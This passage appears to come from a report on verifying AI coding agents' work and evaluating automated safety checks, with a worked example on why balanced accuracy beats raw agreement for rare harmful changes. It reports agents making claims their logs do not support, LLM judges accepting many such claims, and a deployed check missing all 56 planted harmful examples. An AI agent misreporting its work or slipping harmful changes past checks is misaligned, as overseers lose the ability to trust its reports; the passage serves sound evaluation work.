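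LLM judges can't yet reliably check reports either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to decide whether the log supported an agent's claims, and compared 99 of its verdicts with hand coding. Of the 63 claims the human coder found unsupported, the judge accepted 37. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions about how often agents make false claims. *Information Needs in Code Review* proposes short summaries in which every item links to the logged steps behind it. This would let a reviewer check a claim directly, but the proposal still needs testing with reviewers.

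### Why average agreement hides rare errors

If harmful changes are rare, a check can miss most of them and still agree with human reviewers nearly all the time. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, 0.3% of all actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The developer may have wanted many of these, but the figure suggests how rare dangerous events could be.

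Suppose a company can choose between two automatic checks to run on 10,000 rewritten instructions, of which 30 (0.3%) contain a harmful change.

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes caught | 6 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| False alarms | 100 of 9,970 | 499 of 9,970 |
| Agreement with the correct verdict | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.5% | 92.5% |

Check A has the higher agreement but misses 80% of the harmful changes. A program that accepted every change would have even higher agreement, 99.7%, but would catch no harmful ones. Balanced accuracy ranks the checks correctly because it gives harmful and harmless cases equal weight.

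Check B requires a person to read 526 flagged instructions instead of 106. Those 420 extra reviews catch 21 more harmful changes, or one for every 20 extra reviews. Check B is therefore the better choice if missing a harmful change is worse than doing 20 extra reviews, which is almost certainly true for drug instructions.

Ordinary validation can miss this difference. If 0.3% of instructions contain a harmful change, a random sample of 200 would have a 55% chance of containing none (0.997²⁰⁰ = 0.55), so both checks could look excellent. Testers need to add harmful examples on purpose. Frias did this with the deployed check, which raised no alarm for any of the 56 harmful examples. Because those were test cases, the result shows that the check would miss such changes, but not how often they occur in real use or whether any has caused harm.
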